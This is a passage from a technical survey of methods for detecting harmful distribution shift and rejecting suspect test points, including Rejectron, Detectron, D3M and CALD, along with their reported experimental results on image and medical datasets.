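An experiment tested such handovers in LunarLander, a simulated landing on the moon. The training environment had no wind, and the test environment had a sideways wind and a stronger random push at the start. Each of 20 trials used 30 labelled and 30 unlabelled runs, and three validators monitored the policy. As θ increased, the share of training runs with a handover quickly fell to nearly 0%, while the share of test runs fell much more slowly. At θ = 2, the learner reliably detected the changed environment. Adding validators led to more handovers, but this effect soon levelled off.

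The theorem does not cover this experiment, because a heuristic chose the validators. It sampled policies that roughly fitted the training data and picked those that differed most from π₀ on the test runs. The experiment also tested only one task and one kind of shift.

### Rejecting a whole set that does not exist yet

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues compare their model to testable learning, treating each decision to answer or abstain as a test. Completeness corresponds to abstaining on few genuine points, and soundness to making few mistakes. Each test covers only one point, and the learner cannot take back earlier answers, so the closest it can come to rejecting a whole stream is to abstain on every point from some round onward.

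Rejecting the whole test set would be a bad rule when an adversary can insert points, because one strange point in the first round could make the learner refuse all the genuine points that follow. TDS learning permits this rejection because the test set no longer follows P, but the sequential model counts each of those refusals as an error.

Stopping for good after one doubtful step makes more sense in imitation learning, because a policy that has departed from the expert may reach states that appear in no recording. The learner then rejects the rest of the run, which is more than a single test point but less than a whole test set.

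Hospital B could also give each patient a prediction immediately and run a TDS learner on the day's records in the evening. Suppose the learner accepts the records with an error bound of 1%, and its classifier disagrees with the day's predictions on 2% of them. Then at most about 3% of the day's predictions were wrong, provided the records are independent draws from a single distribution Q. This check is useful only if the true outcomes stay unknown for a long time, since otherwise the hospital can count its mistakes directly.

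## Experiments with pointwise and whole-set rejection

Researchers have tested only a few of these algorithms on data, and in simplified form, using ordinary trained classifiers instead of the exact search that the proofs assume. They tested pointwise rejection on handwritten letters and traffic signs, and whole-set decisions on photographs and medical records.

### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested pointwise rejection on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. The task was to recognise eight lower-case letters, and the training sample from P contained 7,000 images of each. They built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each consisted of fresh lower-case letters from P, and the other half was as follows:

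- **Adversarial:** For each letter, an adversary found one image that the trained classifier got wrong. It made 3,000 near-copies, each with a tiny change to the brightness of one pixel.
- **Natural:** The test set contained 3,000 upper-case versions of each letter, which counted as the same letter.

The experiment used URejectron, the variant of Rejectron that ignores labels. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced its search for pairs of functions with a single round of training a classifier to tell training images from test images. The selector rejected every image that this classifier scored as too typical of the test set. A second classifier, trained on P, identified the letters. For both tasks they tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a small neural network. When identifying letters, the random forest misclassified 3.6% of fresh images from P and the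 neural network misclassified 1.3%.

By moving the rejection threshold, they traced curves of the rejection rate on P against the error rate among the answered test images. With a suitable threshold both rates were low on both test sets, and most of the rejected images were adversarial or upper-case. They gave no exact figures for URejectron, but they did for SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone:

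| Images | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| From P | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test set | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate probably refers only to the adversarial half. SelectiveNet made almost no errors on images from P, so at most about 48% of its answers on the whole set could be wrong. It handled the upper-case letters well, but it had fixed its accepted region before the adversary began copying mistakes.

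These results support the use of unlabelled test data, but they barely test URejectron's search, because thousands of copies of one image are easy to recognise as a group. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that telling P from Q may be enough in some applications, though the guarantees need the full algorithm. Those guarantees would still be weak at this sample size. Halfspaces on an image's 784 pixels have VC dimension 785, and with 56,000 images the theorem allows error and rejection rates of up to 69% each. Neural networks typically have a much higher VC dimension.

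*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) repeated the test on traffic signs with ResNet18, a standard image network. URejectron worked as expected against altered images from a transfer attack, which an attacker computes on one network and uses against another. But the selector accepted other altered images that were almost identical to clean ones, and these caused large errors. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) describes a similar set-up with ten kinds of sign, again with a single round. Without a selector, its classifier labelled only 3.66% of the images correctly under one attack and none under another.

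These failures show that the simplified version lacks the theorem's protection against every adversary. They don't contradict the theorem, because nobody ran the search it requires. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) describes the results of combining unlabelled test data with rejection as mixed, and proposes another practical algorithm for image networks.

### Detectron

Rejectron's idea can also produce a single verdict on a whole test set. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built such a test, called Detectron, for a classifier f that is already in use. It works as follows:

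1. Start from f and train a new classifier to predict the correct labels on the training data but to disagree with f on the test points.
2. Set aside the test points on which the new classifier disagrees with f. Repeat step 1 on the others, with up to five new classifiers in total.
3. Compute φ, the share of test points on which at least one new classifier disagrees with f.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a hundred times with samples of the same size from P in place of the test set. Raise an alarm if φ for the test set exceeds the 95th percentile of these values.

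Detectron's new classifiers correspond to Rejectron's rivals. Rejectron makes n + 1 copies of every training point, so 56,000 images would become more than three billion rows. Detectron instead gives each of the m test points a weight of 1/(m + 1). With 20 test points, disagreeing on all of them has a total weight of 20/21, which is less than the weight of one correct training label.

With two labels, disagreeing with f means predicting the other label. With more labels, Detectron's loss function rewards the new classifier for spreading its probability evenly over all labels except the one f predicts.

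Overfitting is a greater problem in practice than in the theory. A large network can memorise a handful of test points and disagree with f on all of them, even if they come from P. After enough training, φ reaches 100% whether or not there is a shift, which makes the test useless. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early, for instance when accuracy on held-out data from P falls by more than five percentage points.

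They tried three shifts that were known to harm the classifier:

- **CIFAR-10:** Q was a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.
- **Camelyon17:** The task was to find cancer in tissue images, and Q came from a different hospital. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81%.
- **Heart disease:** P was patients from Cleveland and Hungary, and Q was patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUC, the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

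For each dataset and sample size, 100 test sets were drawn and the alarms counted, with the false-alarm rate set to 5%. The table compares Detectron with the best earlier method in each row. The entropy variant averages the probabilities predicted by f and the new classifiers, and compares the entropy of this average on the test points with its entropy on points from P.

| Dataset | Test points | Best earlier method | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
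|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 42% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 51% | 57% | 88% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 98% | 82% | 100% |

The advantage is clearest on Camelyon17, where ten images were nearly always enough. On CIFAR-10 with ten or twenty images, the differences are smaller than the standard error of about five percentage points. On the heart data with 50 patients, the disagreement variant did worse than a simpler test, which trains a classifier on half of the test data to tell P from Q and checks it on the other half. That test needs more data because it splits the sample, and it did not match the entropy variant until about 40 patients.

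The new classifiers also appear useful for rejecting single points. On CIFAR-10, Ginsberg and colleagues trained up to ten of them and measured f's accuracy on the images where every new classifier agreed with f. This accuracy rose as they added classifiers, so f had often misclassified the images that Detectron set aside first.

### What silence does and does not guarantee

Step 4 gives Detectron a form of completeness, since it reports no shift 95% of the time when Q equals P. But Detectron has no counterpart to soundness. On test sets of ten CIFAR-10 images, the entropy variant failed to report a shift 65% of the time, although f's accuracy had dropped by ten percentage points.

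More test data would not always help. Ginsberg and colleagues give an example in which the true boundary between two labels is a curve, but the model's boundary can only be a straight line. All the lines that fit the training data may agree on a distant group of test points and be wrong about them, so Detectron finds no disagreement. Rejectron has the same limitation when the class C is too simple, as in the earlier threshold example.

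Detectron also measures disagreement only relative to P. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping the training when φ is roughly 50% on samples from P. Suppose the alarm threshold is 60% and φ is 55% on the test set. Detectron would not raise an alarm, even though its classifiers disagree with f on more than half of the test points, while Rejectron would continue to reject points.

Detectron can work with ten test points because it guarantees much less than a bound on both errors and rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that when an adversary has altered the test set, keeping both below ε requires, for some classes, on the order of d_VC/ε² training points and as many test points.

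### Newer tests for harmful shift

Since 2025, researchers have improved Detectron's loss function and looked for alternatives that need less computation. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two labels, minimising Detectron's loss may not maximise disagreement, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose there are five labels, and at some input disagreeing with f is worth twice as much as agreeing. The new classifier should disagree there, but the loss is smallest when the classifier gives f's label a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four 1/6, so it still predicts f's label.

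Their replacement loss lowers the probability of f's label but doesn't specify how to divide the rest, so the classifier can put the remaining 2/3 on a single label. They tested it on the heart data with the original five grades of disease. The AUC, which here measures how well the test separates shifted from unshifted samples, rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with twenty. The two losses are identical when there are only two labels, so the earlier results on Camelyon17 and heart disease don't change.

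Detectron also needs the training data and further training every time it checks a test set. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both. The last layer of the network produces a probability distribution over scores, from which D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions. D3M raises an alarm if the largest disagreement between these sets and the network's average prediction is unusually high compared with the disagreement on samples from P.

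D3M takes less computation than Detectron but has not clearly beaten it. D3M detected 89% of the shifted Camelyon17 samples of ten images, against 97% for Detectron, and 25% of the shifted heart samples of twenty patients, against 57%. The comparison favours D3M, because it was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures match those published in 2022 for a rate of 5% and leave out the stronger entropy variant. On hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the accuracy of a model trained on earlier patients hardly changed, D3M raised few false alarms.

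*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., November 2026) adapted the idea to tabular foundation models, which are networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows without further training. Its method, CALD, briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's original predictions on a test batch while staying correct on a small labelled sample from P. If the batch resembles P, these goals conflict and the loss on the labelled sample stays high, so an unusually low loss triggers an alarm.

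They tested CALD with two foundation models on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 points. Seven of the shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmful. With the better of the two models for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of these seven datasets and 71% on the heart data. Detection on Camelyon17 was 100% with one model and 19% with the other. They chose the learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, although a fixed rate performed about as well on average.

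Avoiding false alarms under harmless shifts was harder. H-divergence, one of the earlier tests in the Detectron study, raised an alarm on at least 68% of batches for every harmless shift. CALD did better overall, but on a dataset about diabetes patients it raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches, although accuracy had risen by 2.3 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such errors are hard to avoid because accuracy depends only on how much of Q falls where the model is wrong, while CALD's signal responds to changes anywhere. CALD cannot distinguish these changes without test labels. They also proved that the signal appears under sufficiently severe shifts, but the theorem's condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

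The comparison of CALD with 15 other methods did not include Detectron, so there is no direct ranking of the two. Detectron's entropy variant is still a strong option for small test sets and ordinary classifiers, preferably with the corrected loss when there are more than two labels.

### Why TDS learners and polynomial filters remain untested

There appear to be no published experiments with TDS learners or polynomial filters. One obstacle is the number of products of coordinates they must handle. The 784 pixels of an EMNIST image give about 300,000 products of degree up to 2 and 16 billion of degree up to 4, and the guarantees often require a much higher degree.

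With small datasets, the problem is instead the number of samples. The heart experiment used only nine features, which give 92,378 products of degree up to 10, and a computer can handle that many. But the dataset has only 920 patients, so some polynomials are 0 for every training patient and large for many test patients. A filter that compared these samples could use such polynomials to reject almost anyone, even without a shift.

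An ordinary computer can run each round of the spectral filter with 100 features and degree 2. This would be enough to remove gross typing errors from hospital B's records, but at such a low degree the filter guarantees little about the remaining predictions. The learner for halfspaces through the origin is also fast enough to run, but its guarantee requires Gaussian measurements and labels that follow a halfspace. Real patient records are unlikely to satisfy either condition.
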